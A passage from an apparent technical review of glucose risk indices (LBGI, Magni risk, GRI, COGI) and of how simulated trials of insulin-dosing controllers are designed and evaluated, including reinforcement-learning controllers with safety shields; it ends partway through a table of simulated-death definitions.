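The index separates B from C because squaring makes the penalty grow steeply as glucose falls. It also has better evidence behind it than most glucose measures. Kovatchev reports that the LBGI, calculated from finger-prick readings, typically accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in significant lows over the next three to six months, whereas the DCCT investigators could predict only about 8% of severe episodes from known variables, including HbA1c. *Glycemic Variability and Control by CGM in Healthy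 Older and Young Adults* gives the usual bands for the risk of severe hypoglycaemia, which are low for an LBGI below 2.5, moderate for 2.5 to 5 and high for above 5.

These bands describe people with ordinary patterns of lows and can mislead when applied to an unusual trace. Trace C sits on the line between moderate and high risk, yet this person spends over an hour a day at a glucose level that could kill them. This happens because the LBGI averages the risk from those 144 readings over all 2,880. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* explains that a raised LBGI can come from many mild lows, a few deep ones or a mixture. Someone who spent 48% of the time at 65 mg/dL and the rest at 112.5 mg/dL would also score 5.0.

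The LBGI can mislead when a controller aims for tight control, because it adds some risk for every reading below its neutral point of 112.5 mg/dL, including healthy ones. A constant 90 mg/dL gives an LBGI of 1.7, which is higher than trace B's, even though it involves no lows. Kovatchev notes that 112.5 is a zero-risk value for people with diabetes and not a normal fasting level. An LBGI that rises after a change of controller may therefore mean either more lows or simply lower glucose within the range, which can be distinguished by checking TBR and time below 54 mg/dL.

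The sensor's lower limit also affects the LBGI. The simulated sensor that Fox and colleagues used cannot report a value below 40 mg/dL, where the risk is 36.4. With this sensor, trace C would have an LBGI of 1.8 instead of 5.0 and would look only slightly worse than B. True glucose in a simulation can also fall below 20 mg/dL, the bottom of Kovatchev's scale, and the formula then gives risk values above 100 (193 at 10 mg/dL, for example). An evaluator should say whether the calculation limits such values.

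### Checking the constants

Errors are common in the printed formulas, so anyone calculating these indices should test the code on a few known values. The risk should be zero at 112.5 mg/dL, 100 at both 20 and 600, and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* confirms that 70 and 180 carry equal risk on this scale. A result of about 233 at 112.5 means the code used base-10 logarithms, which is an easy mistake because some papers write "log" for the natural logarithm.

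Kovatchev's 2012 article prints the index formulas with an extra square around each risk value. Used as printed, they would give trace B an LBGI of 41, which is implausible because the risk bands end at 5. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, gives the same steps without the extra square. The constants are 1.509, 1.084 and 5.381 for glucose in mg/dL, and 1.794, 1.026 and 1.861 for glucose in mmol/L.

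LBGI values from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated with the same constants. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2008) used the same form of equation with the constants 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156. These constants give trace B an LBGI of about 4.1, which would move it from the low-risk band to the moderate one. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* refitted the constants for a sensor that reads from 40 to 500 mg/dL.

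### The Magni risk function

Engineers often use a related function, which Fox and colleagues attribute to a 2007 paper by Magni and others. Researchers also use it as a reward when they train controllers. It has the same shape but different constants:

Magni risk(g) = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The constants make the risk equal 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. At 70, the logarithm is 4.2485, and raising it to the power 0.8353 gives 3.3478. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.4454, multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581, and ten times the square is 25.0. At 280, the logarithm is 5.6348, and raising it to the same power gives 4.2385. The difference is then +0.4453, so the risk is again 25.0.

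The preprint by Fox and colleagues prints this function with two mistakes. The first constant appears as 3.35506, with an extra 3, and a misplaced bracket makes it multiply only the logarithm term. As printed, the function gives 553 at 70 mg/dL and 1,087 at 280, although the same paragraph states that both should be 25. It also keeps falling as glucose drops to about 3 mg/dL, so it would assign a much lower risk to 20 than to 70. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, from 2022, repeats the wrong constant. With the bracket in the right place, that constant gives 22.3 instead of 25 at both 70 and 280, an error that is easy to miss.

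| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100.0 | 210.7 |
| 45 | 28.7 | 68.8 |
| 54 | 18.5 | 48.0 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

Both functions assign high risk to deep lows, but they score ordinary glucose levels differently. A reading of 70 mg/dL carries the same risk as one of 180 mg/dL on Kovatchev's scale and one of 280 mg/dL on Magni's. Magni's neutral point is also higher, at about 139 mg/dL, so a controller that minimised Magni risk would hold glucose almost at the top of the tight range. Average Magni risk is 2.5 for trace A, 5.6 for B and 12.7 for C, so it separates B from C as the LBGI does. However, it adds the risks from lows and highs together, so the average does not show which of them caused a high score.

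### The Glycemia Risk Index

A *composite score* combines several glucose measures into one number using fixed weights. The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) uses the percentage of time in the four clinical bands outside the target range:

GRI = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

The best GRI is 0, and any result above 100 counts as 100. Trace A has 25% of its time in the high band, so its GRI is 0.8 × 25 = 20. Traces B and C each get 0.8 × 20 = 16 for the highs and 3.0 × 5 = 15 for the lows, for a total of 31.

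The weights come from clinicians' opinions, which Klonoff and colleagues collected. They took 14-day traces from 225 adults on insulin, with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, from four earlier trials. They then asked 330 clinicians, each of whom reviewed at least 20 such traces a month, to rank them from best to worst. Because 225 traces are too many to rank at once, each clinician ranked three sets of five, and every trace appeared in 22 sets. The researchers averaged the ranks and converted them to percentiles, with 0 for the best trace and 100 for the worst.

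They then used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted these percentiles. An initial fit showed that clinicians treated a point of time in the low band as 0.8 times as bad as one in the very low band, and a point in the high band as half as bad as one in the very high band. This gave two components, one for lows and one for highs:

low component = very low + 0.8 × low

high component = very high + 0.5 × high

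A further regression gave weights of 3.0 for the low component and 1.6 for the high component. Multiplying through produces the four weights in the formula.

The GRI reproduces the clinicians' rankings well, with a correlation of 0.95. It explains 90% of their variation, compared with 82% for TIR alone. A simpler model with just TIR and TBR achieved much of that improvement, explaining 89%.

Trace C's GRI score of 31 falls in the second-best of the five 20-point zones defined by Klonoff and colleagues, and it is better than the average of 43 for people in the data set who used an ordinary insulin pump. But the clinicians' rankings offer no guidance on a trace like C, because the weights were fitted to data from real people who had got through two weeks of ordinary life, none of whom spent an hour a day at 20 mg/dL. A simulated patient under a bad controller can do so, which makes the GRI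 riskier to use in simulation than in a clinic.

### COGI

The Composite Continuous Glucose Monitoring Index (COGI) runs the other way, from 0 for the worst control to 100 for the best. Leelarathna, Thabit and colleagues, in *Evaluating glucose control with a novel Composite Continuous Glucose Monitoring Index (COGI)*, published it in 2019. It has three parts, each scored out of 100:

COGI = 0.50 × TIR score + 0.35 × low score + 0.15 × variability score

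The TIR score is the TIR percentage. The low score is 100 when TBR is zero and falls linearly to zero when TBR reaches 15%. The variability score is 100 when the SD is 18 mg/dL or less and falls linearly to zero at 108 mg/dL.

For trace B, TIR contributes 0.50 × 75 = 37.5. TBR is 5%, a third of 15%, so the low score is 66.7 and contributes 23.3. The SD is 37.6, which gives a variability score of 78.3 and a contribution of 11.7. The total is 72.6. Trace C has the same TIR and TBR, and its larger SD puts its total only half a point below trace B's.

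| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| TBR, and time below 54 mg/dL | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 140 | 132 | 131 |
| CV | 24.7% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| LBGI | 0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| HBGI | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| GRI (lower is better) | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| COGI (higher is better) | 84.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

The LBGI is the only measure in the table that differs widely between B and C. C would score better on mean glucose and therefore on HbA1c.

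The inventors of COGI agreed on its weights among themselves, which they call a pragmatic decision. They gave TIR half the total because it was the component most likely to follow HbA1c and so to reflect long-term complications. They weighted lows above variability because the fear and danger of lows are a major barrier to near-normal glucose. These reasons sensibly support the order of the weights but do not explain why lows should get 35% rather than 25% or 60%.

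Someone whose glucose stayed at exactly 300 mg/dL all day would score 50 on the COGI, with full marks for avoiding lows and for steadiness, although Leelarathna and colleagues suggest that a score of 50 means glucose control half as good as a healthy person's. The component for low readings cannot fall below zero, so once TBR has reached 15%, turning more high readings into low ones changes the COGI only through the SD. The paper also gives an incorrect score of 90.6 for a healthy person with 2% of readings below 70 mg/dL; its own formula gives about 94.3.

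Li and colleagues calculate COGI with their narrower range of 4 to 8 mmol/L. The same glucose trace can score much lower this way, so the values are not comparable with those from the 2019 formula.

### The exchange rate in a composite

Any weighted score implies how much extra time in range makes up for time below range. Dividing their weights per percentage point gives the ratio. In COGI, each additional percentage point of TBR lowers the TBR component score by 100 ÷ 15 = 6.67, which lowers the total by 0.35 × 6.67 = 2.33. Each additional point of TIR raises the total by 0.50. One point of TBR therefore offsets 2.33 ÷ 0.50 = 4.7 points of TIR. Over a day, 14 minutes below 70 mg/dL offset 67 minutes in range.

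A controller that moves from 70% TIR and 1% TBR to 89% TIR and 5% TBR therefore keeps about the same COGI if variability does not change. The score would not show that the controller's users now exceed the 2019 consensus panel's 4% limit on time below 70 mg/dL.

In the GRI, one percentage point of time below 54 mg/dL adds as much to the score as 3.0 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 percentage points between 181 and 250, or about 1.9 above 250. A minute at 53 mg/dL adds only a quarter more than a minute at 69, and a minute at 20 adds the same as one at 53.

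The two composites can rank the same controllers in opposite orders because they weight low glucose differently relative to high glucose. A new trace D has 81% of readings at 120 mg/dL, 17% at 200 and 2% at 45. Compared with trace A, it has eight points less high glucose and two points more very low glucose, or four points less high for each extra point of very low. On the GRI, 3.75 points less high glucose offsets one extra point of very low, so D scores better. On COGI, offsetting one extra point of low glucose takes 5.7 points less high glucose, since one point becomes low and 4.7 move into range, so A scores better.

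| | A | D | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR | 75% | 81% | D |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0% | 2% | A |
| GRI | 20.0 | 19.6 | D |
| COGI | 84.7 | 83.4 | A |

D spends 2% of the time below 54 mg/dL, twice the recommended limit of 1%, yet it has the better TIR and GRI. An evaluator who saw only the GRI would conclude that the controllers were about equally good, with D slightly better.

### When a composite helps

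People who treat diabetes have to weigh lows against highs, and a composite score at least does so openly and consistently. A standard sensor report contains seven measures, and a change in treatment usually improves some and worsens others. TIR alone is a poor substitute for all seven. In Klonoff and colleagues' data, TIR's correlation with TBR was 0.01. Among traces with about 70% TIR, the clinicians' percentile ranged from 25 to 62, partly because some people's out-of-range readings were low and others' were high.

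A composite can also show a benefit that HbA1c misses. Leelarathna and colleagues recalculated the results of HypoDE, a trial of continuous sensors in people who injected insulin and had trouble noticing lows or had suffered severe ones. HbA1c differed by only 0.03 percentage points between the groups, but COGI was 66.7 with sensors and 53.4 in the comparison group. They suggest that combining several effects may give a trial more statistical power. In HypoDE, though, most of the gain came from fewer lows, so TBR would also have shown the benefit and made clear what had improved.

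Statistical power is also a doubtful advantage for judging safety, because the part of the score that varies most will dominate it, and in most groups that part is high glucose. Applying the GRI weights to the average patient in the original data set gives a score of about 49, of which lows contribute fewer than 10 points, so the GRI mostly follows TIR. *Impact of glucose variability on the assessment of the glycemia risk index* found a correlation of −0.92 between the GRI and TIR, but only 0.48 between the GRI and time below 54 mg/dL. Among 147 children in Saudi Arabia who rarely had lows, *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* found that those with a worse GRI tended to spend less time below 70 mg/dL, so a better average GRI in a group like that is not evidence of fewer lows.

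The most serious objection is that nobody has derived either set of weights from patient outcomes. Klonoff and colleagues call this the most important limitation of the GRI, and add that a different group of clinicians might have ranked the traces differently. They expect the index to predict long-term complications because it follows TIR so closely. They may well be right, but following TIR is little evidence that the index predicts severe hypoglycaemia, which TIR barely reflects. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, still calls for studies of how well the GRI predicts complications. It also notes that the score ignores the time of day, so a low at 3 a.m. counts the same as one at lunch with a colleague present.

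For an insulin controller, the hardest part of a composite score to defend is trading lows against time in range at a fixed rate, which implies that enough time in range can make up for a fatal low. It is safer to set limits on lows first, reject any controller that exceeds them, and use a composite only to compare those that remain. The components should appear beside the total, as in *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults*, which reanalysed the Swedish GOLD trial and tested the low and high parts of the GRI separately. In a simulation, the evaluator should also report the LBGI calculated from true glucose and the lowest value that each virtual patient reached. For traces B and C, those lowest values are 45 and 20, a difference that the GRI cannot show.

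## Setting up a simulated trial

Developers test a new insulin controller on virtual patients before testing it on people. A simulated overdose harms nobody, and Kovatchev wrote in 2012 that simulating 24 hours of closed-loop control took under two seconds. Evaluators can also simulate emergencies that would be unethical to cause in people or too rare to wait for. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and unannounced meals as examples.

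A simulated trial has four parts, as *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes. The virtual patient is a set of equations that calculates a glucose level from food and insulin. A sensor model adds delay and error to that level, the controller uses the result to set a dose, and a pump model delivers the dose. The program repeats this cycle every few simulated minutes.

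### The UVA/Padova simulator and its copies

The most widely used virtual patients belong to the UVA/Padova simulator, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has since run animal experiments to design a controller. Some teams still use animals to check their controllers, and *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that simulated scenarios cannot include every disturbance of a real test. The FDA's decision replaced only one step before human trials, and did not mean that a controller that does well in the simulator is safe for people.

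The simulator uses 13 differential equations, with 36 parameters that differ from one virtual patient to the next, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, print the equations of a simulator from the same family. Carbohydrate passes through three gut compartments (solid food in the stomach, liquid in the stomach, and the intestine) and then enters the blood. Injected insulin passes through two compartments under the skin before it reaches the blood and the liver, which removes part of it. These stages produce the slow insulin action that makes dosing hard. Leaving out exercise, glucose in the blood follows this balance:

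change in blood glucose = liver output + glucose from the gut − use by the brain − loss in urine − flow into tissue + flow back from tissue

Insulin lowers glucose in two places:

liver output = a − b × blood glucose − c × insulin (never below zero)

tissue use = (d + e × insulin) × tissue glucose ÷ (f + tissue glucose)

The letters a to f stand for some of the patient's parameters. A patient with a large e is sensitive to insulin, so a given dose lowers their glucose more. The last compartment represents glucose in the fluid under the skin, where the sensor sits.

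The developers of the underlying meal model fitted it to data from 204 people without diabetes and 14 with type 2, according to *CarbMetSim*. For type 1 diabetes, the simulator sets the body's own insulin production to zero. The simulator's developers then created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing parameter values at random from distributions, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

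The simulator version matters most for assessing hypoglycaemia. The 2008 version underestimated it, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In 2013 the developers made insulin act more strongly once glucose falls below a threshold and added the body's own glucagon response.

Many papers that cite the FDA's decision used different software. *Simglucose* is a free Python program with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that simglucose is an open-source implementation of equations from 2007, not the commercial simulator that the FDA accepted. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) tests its controller on simglucose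 but presents the results as coming from the "FDA-approved" simulator. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* also uses simglucose and cites the FDA's decision as grounds for claiming high clinical relevance.

The number of simulated patients doesn't show which program a study used, because the commercial version 3.2 also comes with 30 by default, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*. There are good reasons to choose simglucose, which is free and runs in Python, where most machine learning happens. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* notes that the commercial version confines algorithms to Matlab Simulink. But the FDA's acceptance doesn't extend to simglucose, and because its equations predate the 2013 correction, it probably tends to understate lows, as the early version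 did.

### Patients and their settings

The choice of virtual patients can change the headline figure a great deal. Screven and colleagues ran the dosing algorithm of Trio, an open-source AID system, on all 30 simglucose patients without meal announcements. The original version of the algorithm gave these averages:

| Group | TIR | Glycemia Risk Index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 93.0% | 14.9 |
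| Adolescents | 84.1% | 21.2 |
| Children | 77.6% | 35.6 |
| All 30 | 84.9% | 23.9 |

If they had tested only adults, they could have reported a TIR 8 points higher for the same software. Adult-only tests are common, but they cannot support claims about children. Liu and colleagues used three virtual adults, and *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Naik, Manzoni and colleagues, 2025) used ten from the commercial simulator.

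Each virtual patient also needs therapy settings, such as a correction factor, and bad settings can make a good controller look dangerous. In Screven and colleagues' study, Simglucose's default settings gave several patients too much insulin. The researchers simulated 14 days of random meals and weakened each affected patient's settings until time below 70 mg/dL fell under 4%. They then kept the settings unchanged while comparing two versions of the algorithm on a separate meal plan. Two children, aged 9 and 10, never got under 4%, because further changes raised their high glucose without reducing their lows much, but the researchers kept both in the results. Dropping "unstable" patients like these can easily improve an average, so a paper should account for every patient in the cohort.

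Developers commonly set a controller's parameters by exhaustive search over the simulator's own virtual patients, according to *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri, 2026). If they then report its results on those same patients, the score partly reflects how well the parameters were fitted to them. An evaluator therefore needs to hold some patients back until the controller is final.

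### Meals and carbohydrate errors

A regular meal plan makes a controller that can learn it look better than it would with irregular meals. Liu and colleagues used the same meals every day: 50 g of carbohydrate at 08:00, 70 g at 12:30, 15 g at 16:00 and 60 g at 19:00. Their controller trained on this plan for 30 days and was tested on it for the next 14. It also gave insulin for scheduled or predicted meals. Even so, two of the three adults spent 9.1% and 7.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, about twice the recommended limit.

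Screven and colleagues let each meal start at any minute within an hour-long window, varied its size by about 10% either way and added a snack on half the days. Naik and colleagues varied meal size more, from 15 to 50 g at breakfast and from 50 to 90 g at lunch. Real eating is still less regular than either meal plan. A harder plan would include skipped meals, a late restaurant dinner and a snack the user forgets to announce.

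Naik and colleagues show how to add human error. Their baseline has exact carbohydrate counts and prompt announcements, and nine further scenarios introduce mistakes, including a background rate set 25% too high or too low and meal estimates wrong by up to 25%. When virtual users overestimated their carbohydrate, low-glucose events rose from 0.4 to as many as 2.7 per person over five days. An evaluator who looked only at TIR would have missed this harm, because average TIR was 92.8%, slightly better than the baseline's 92.0%.

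All nine scenarios also delayed meal announcements by up to 30 minutes, but the baseline did not, so the comparison mixes two kinds of error. Introducing errors one at a time and then in combination makes their effects easier to separate.

The evaluator must also decide how virtual patients treat low glucose. In Naik and colleagues' runs, every virtual patient takes 15 g of fast carbohydrate whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and again every 15 minutes until it recovers. A real person may be asleep and not treat the low. Prompt rescue shortens every low and can hide an insulin overdose, so the evaluator should count the rescues and repeat some nights without them. Kashani and colleagues add a penalty for each day's rescue treatments to the score their controller is designed to minimise.

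### Sensor noise, daily rhythms and length

Sensor errors tend to persist, and a sensor that reads 10% high may do so for hours. A controller therefore can't remove most of the error by averaging several readings, as it could if each reading's error were independent. Kwon and colleagues model sensor error with a slowly drifting scale factor between 0.9 and 1.1, plus random noise and occasional gaps. To compare two controllers fairly, the evaluator gives both the same sequence of errors by starting the random-number generator from the same number, or seed. Screven and colleagues matched the meals and the sensor noise this way.

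A simulated trial needs more than one random seed, because a dosing algorithm can react sharply to tiny differences and a single run could miss this. In one of Screven and colleagues' replays, a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in an intermediate value led two versions of the algorithm to forecast 140 and 223 mg/dL, and the version with the higher forecast gave more insulin.

Insulin sensitivity also varies over the day, and many people need more insulin around dawn. In the 2008 and 2013 versions of UVA/Padova, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. A 2017 version corrects this, but *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* notes that commercial version 3.2 has no daily rhythm. Without that rhythm, a single background insulin rate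 can suit the whole day, and the controller is never tested during hours when that rate would be too high. Users of these versions have to add the variation themselves.

The run has to be long enough for the starting conditions to stop affecting the results. Kashani and colleagues estimate that these effects fade within four to six hours, which is up to a quarter of a one-day run. Adaptive controllers need much longer runs. Kashani and colleagues' method, which adjusts two settings daily, raised TIR by 2% after four weeks and 4% after 17 weeks in 100 virtual adults from the accepted simulator, with varying meals and insulin sensitivity. Measuring rare harms takes even more simulated time.

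Some scenarios deliberately start with glucose too low or too high. Naik and colleagues simulated single days of this kind, but their figures for one scenario cannot all be right. They report 75.1% of time in range and 4.6% above it, which leaves about 20%, or nearly five hours per person, below range. Yet they count only 0.2 low-glucose events per person. Adding up the percentages of time below, in and above range is a quick way to check any paper's figures.

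### Faults, exercise and illness

In a fault test, what happens to the virtual patient must differ from what the controller can observe. To simulate a partly blocked pump, the evaluator delivers half of each dose but tells the controller that the whole dose went in. The controller then overestimates insulin on board and may withhold insulin when the patient has too little. A complete blockage should last at least five hours, long enough for most of the remaining insulin to disappear. The equations do not include ketones, so no virtual patient can develop DKA. As a rough substitute, the evaluator can record how long insulin in the blood stays near zero.

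To simulate a compression low, the evaluator lowers the sensor reading for about an hour at night without changing true glucose. The controller withholds insulin during the false low. If the sleeper then rolls off the sensor and the reading jumps, the controller may wrongly classify the rise as a meal and give a large dose.

Missing readings do the most harm when glucose is changing. Kwon and colleagues' sensor fills a gap by repeating the last value, so a steep fall looks like a flat line. The evaluator should place some gaps during falls and after large doses instead of scattering them at random. The evaluator should also check what the controller does when readings return.

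The controller's own records can also be wrong. Screven and colleagues found an error in Trio's original code that could lose the record that a pump had stopped. The algorithm then counted background insulin that the pump had never delivered. In one 24-hour replay, it gave 0.5 units of insulin that the corrected code withheld.

Simulating exercise requires a different simulator or an added model. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that UVA/Padova does not cover physical activity and uses the OHSU simulator, which does. OHSU has 99 virtual patients, but they derive from data on only 20 people, so they cannot represent the full range of responses to exercise. Kwon and colleagues' simulator models exercise from heart rate, with an immediate effect on glucose and another that continues after the activity ends. It also caps how much glucose exercise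 can remove each minute, to prevent unrealistic lows. An evaluator testing safety during exercise would need to check that the cap does not also prevent lows that could occur in real patients.

Illness is a larger gap. According to Screven and colleagues, Simglucose leaves out both illness and dehydration, and none of the other simulators described here models infection. Infections often raise insulin needs for days and are a common trigger of DKA. At best, an evaluator can approximate illness by reducing a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity for several days, which tests the response to a higher insulin requirement but not to vomiting or loss of appetite.

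### Training on one patient and testing on others

Kwon and colleagues examined whether a controller that is safe for one patient stays safe for others. They tested eight *safe reinforcement learning* algorithms, which maximise a reward under a limit on harm:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

Here the cost rises when glucose leaves the healthy range, and rises steeply at very low or very high levels. PPO-Lag enforces the limit by subtracting the cost from the reward and increasing the cost's weight whenever the controller exceeds the limit. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) instead restricts each training step to changes that it predicts will keep the cost within the limit.

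The researchers adapted the 30 simglucose patients to represent type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. For each combination of diabetes category and age group, they trained a controller on patient 1 alone, using one-day runs, then tested it for seven days on patients 2 to 10. The risk index in the table is Kovatchev's risk averaged over all readings, which equals the sum of the low and high blood glucose indices.

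| Algorithm | TIR, training patient | TIR, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
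| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues required a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both criteria on the training patient, but none did on new patients. PCPO never learned to control glucose.

The drop is large and consistent, but some of it could arise because patient 1 is easier to control than the others. The paper does not test a fixed dosing rule on the same patients, which would have shown how much of the drop this explains. The researchers trained on a single patient, which is a severe test, to reflect how scarce data on individual patients can be. The result shows that a limit on harm during training protects only the kind of patient in the training set, but not how a controller trained on a hundred varied patients would perform.

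The task was also easier than full automation in some ways, yet the controllers still failed the standard. Background insulin was fixed, and the controller recommended mealtime doses and could recommend eating. It received the size and timing of the next scheduled meal up to three hours ahead. The simulator blocked any bolus when the sensor read below 70 mg/dL.

### How the predictive shield works

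Kwon and colleagues add a *predictive shield*, a program that checks the controller's choices during use without retraining the controller. The shield takes the few bolus sizes that the controller rates most highly and pairs each with every possible meal size. For each pair, a neural network that adapts to the patient's recent data forecasts their glucose. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that choice less likely. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield skips the forecast, promotes rescue carbohydrate and penalises all boluses.

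The shield subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a dose's probability, which discourages the dose without forbidding it. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99.9% and a safe one 0.1%. A penalty of 5 divides the odds of the dangerous dose by about 148, from 999 to 1 down to 6.7 to 1, so the controller would still pick it 87% of the time. A penalty of 10 would cut that to about 4%.

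The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 13% to 14%. In type 1 diabetes, the paper gives an average gain of 6.08 points, but the average across all eight algorithms in its table is 4.5. The higher figure is close to the average for the six that improved. CUP and PCPO got very slightly worse, since the shield can only choose among the options a controller proposes.

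Kwon and colleagues also tried a simpler shield with fixed rules. It blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, forces carbohydrate below 70, and forces a correction dose above 250 if little insulin is on board. They judge it a failure because it often lowered TIR. The results for new type 1 patients are more mixed than that:

| | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
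| CPO: TIR | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| CPO: low events | 12.4% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| CPO: high events | 0.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag: TIR | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| PPO-Lag: low events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| PPO-Lag: high events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |

The predictive shield gave better TIR and far fewer highs, but the fixed rules left fewer lows for all eight algorithms. An evaluator who sets a limit on lows before comparing TIR could reasonably prefer the cruder fixed rules, or combine the two shields.

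The predictive shield's forecast check is off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where it matters most. It was turned off there because small errors near the boundary made the shield repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrate. A patient whose glucose is 75 mg/dL and falling therefore depends on the original controller and a fixed rule that discourages large boluses.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the shield's forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL, a dose whose forecast stays above 80 will keep true glucose above 70. They based the 10 mg/dL margin on a typical error of about 4 mg/dL in their main forecasting test, but the average error on new type 1 patients was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. Errors this large cast doubt on the condition, so the proof offers these patients little assurance, though the TIR figures suggest that the shield may still help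 them.

Averaging results over training runs can also hide a dangerous controller, which matters because a hospital would buy only one. The paper averages over three runs, and for type 2 patients without a pump, CPO with the shield had a mean of 9.7% low events with a standard deviation of 16.6. Three non-negative numbers can have that mean and standard deviation only if two are near zero and the third is about 29, so one of the three controllers was apparently dangerous.

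### What a simulator cannot establish

Simulation can test extreme situations and rule out bad designs, but, as Kovatchev notes, it cannot guarantee performance in people. A good result is therefore only a reason to go on to the next test. A virtual patient has a glucose level but no mental state, so it cannot have severe hypoglycaemia in the clinical sense, and researchers have to choose a glucose threshold to represent collapse or death.

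Simulators also model users' behaviour poorly. Screven and colleagues describe how people adjust their settings over weeks to suit the way an algorithm doses. If the software underestimates the effect of insulin, users compensate, and when an update corrects the mistake, the same settings can cause an overdose. A virtual patient with fixed settings would show only the benefit of the correction.

Kwon and colleagues tried to include patient behaviour by letting virtual patients ignore a quarter or half of the recommendations. With half ignored, the shield still added between 1.9 and 5.0 percentage points of TIR, depending on the algorithm. However, they tried four penalty sizes for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest TIR, which biases the figures upwards.

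Results from different simulated trials are rarely comparable. Naik and colleagues warn that scenario design can greatly change the outcome even when studies use the same simulator. Their controller's 92.0% came from ten adults who announced every meal exactly, while Trio's 84.9% came from 30 patients who announced nothing, two thirds of them children and adolescents. To find out which controller is better, researchers would have to run both on the same patients, with the same meals, sensor errors and faults.

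## Counting severe lows and deaths in a simulation

A virtual patient is a set of equations that produces glucose values for as long as the program runs. The equations can push glucose below zero, so Kwon and colleagues set the rate of change to zero when glucose has reached zero and is still falling. If nothing else stopped the run, a virtual patient could stay at zero for an hour and then recover after a meal.

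Death in a simulation is a stopping rule that ends the run when glucose crosses a threshold the researcher has chosen. "Survival" is the share of runs that reach their planned end.

### Definitions of simulated death

Fox and colleagues count a failure when glucose falls below 5 mg/dL, where they consider recovery highly unlikely. Emerson and colleagues use 10 and 1,000 mg/dL, which they regard as the limits of what is physiologically feasible. Kwon and colleagues end a run when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600. Timms, Hettiarachchi and Suominen (2025), in *Comparing Deterministic and Stochastic Reinforcement Learning for Glucose Regulation*, use the range their simulated sensor can detect, 40 to 600. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, use the narrowest limits, labelling glucose below 70 "hypoglycemic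 death" and glucose above 200 "hyperglycemic death".

The table applies these definitions to four invented runs, described by their lowest and highest glucose in mg/dL.

| Study | Counts as death | 65 to 190 | 38 to 250 | 8 to 300 | 90 to 650 | Survival |
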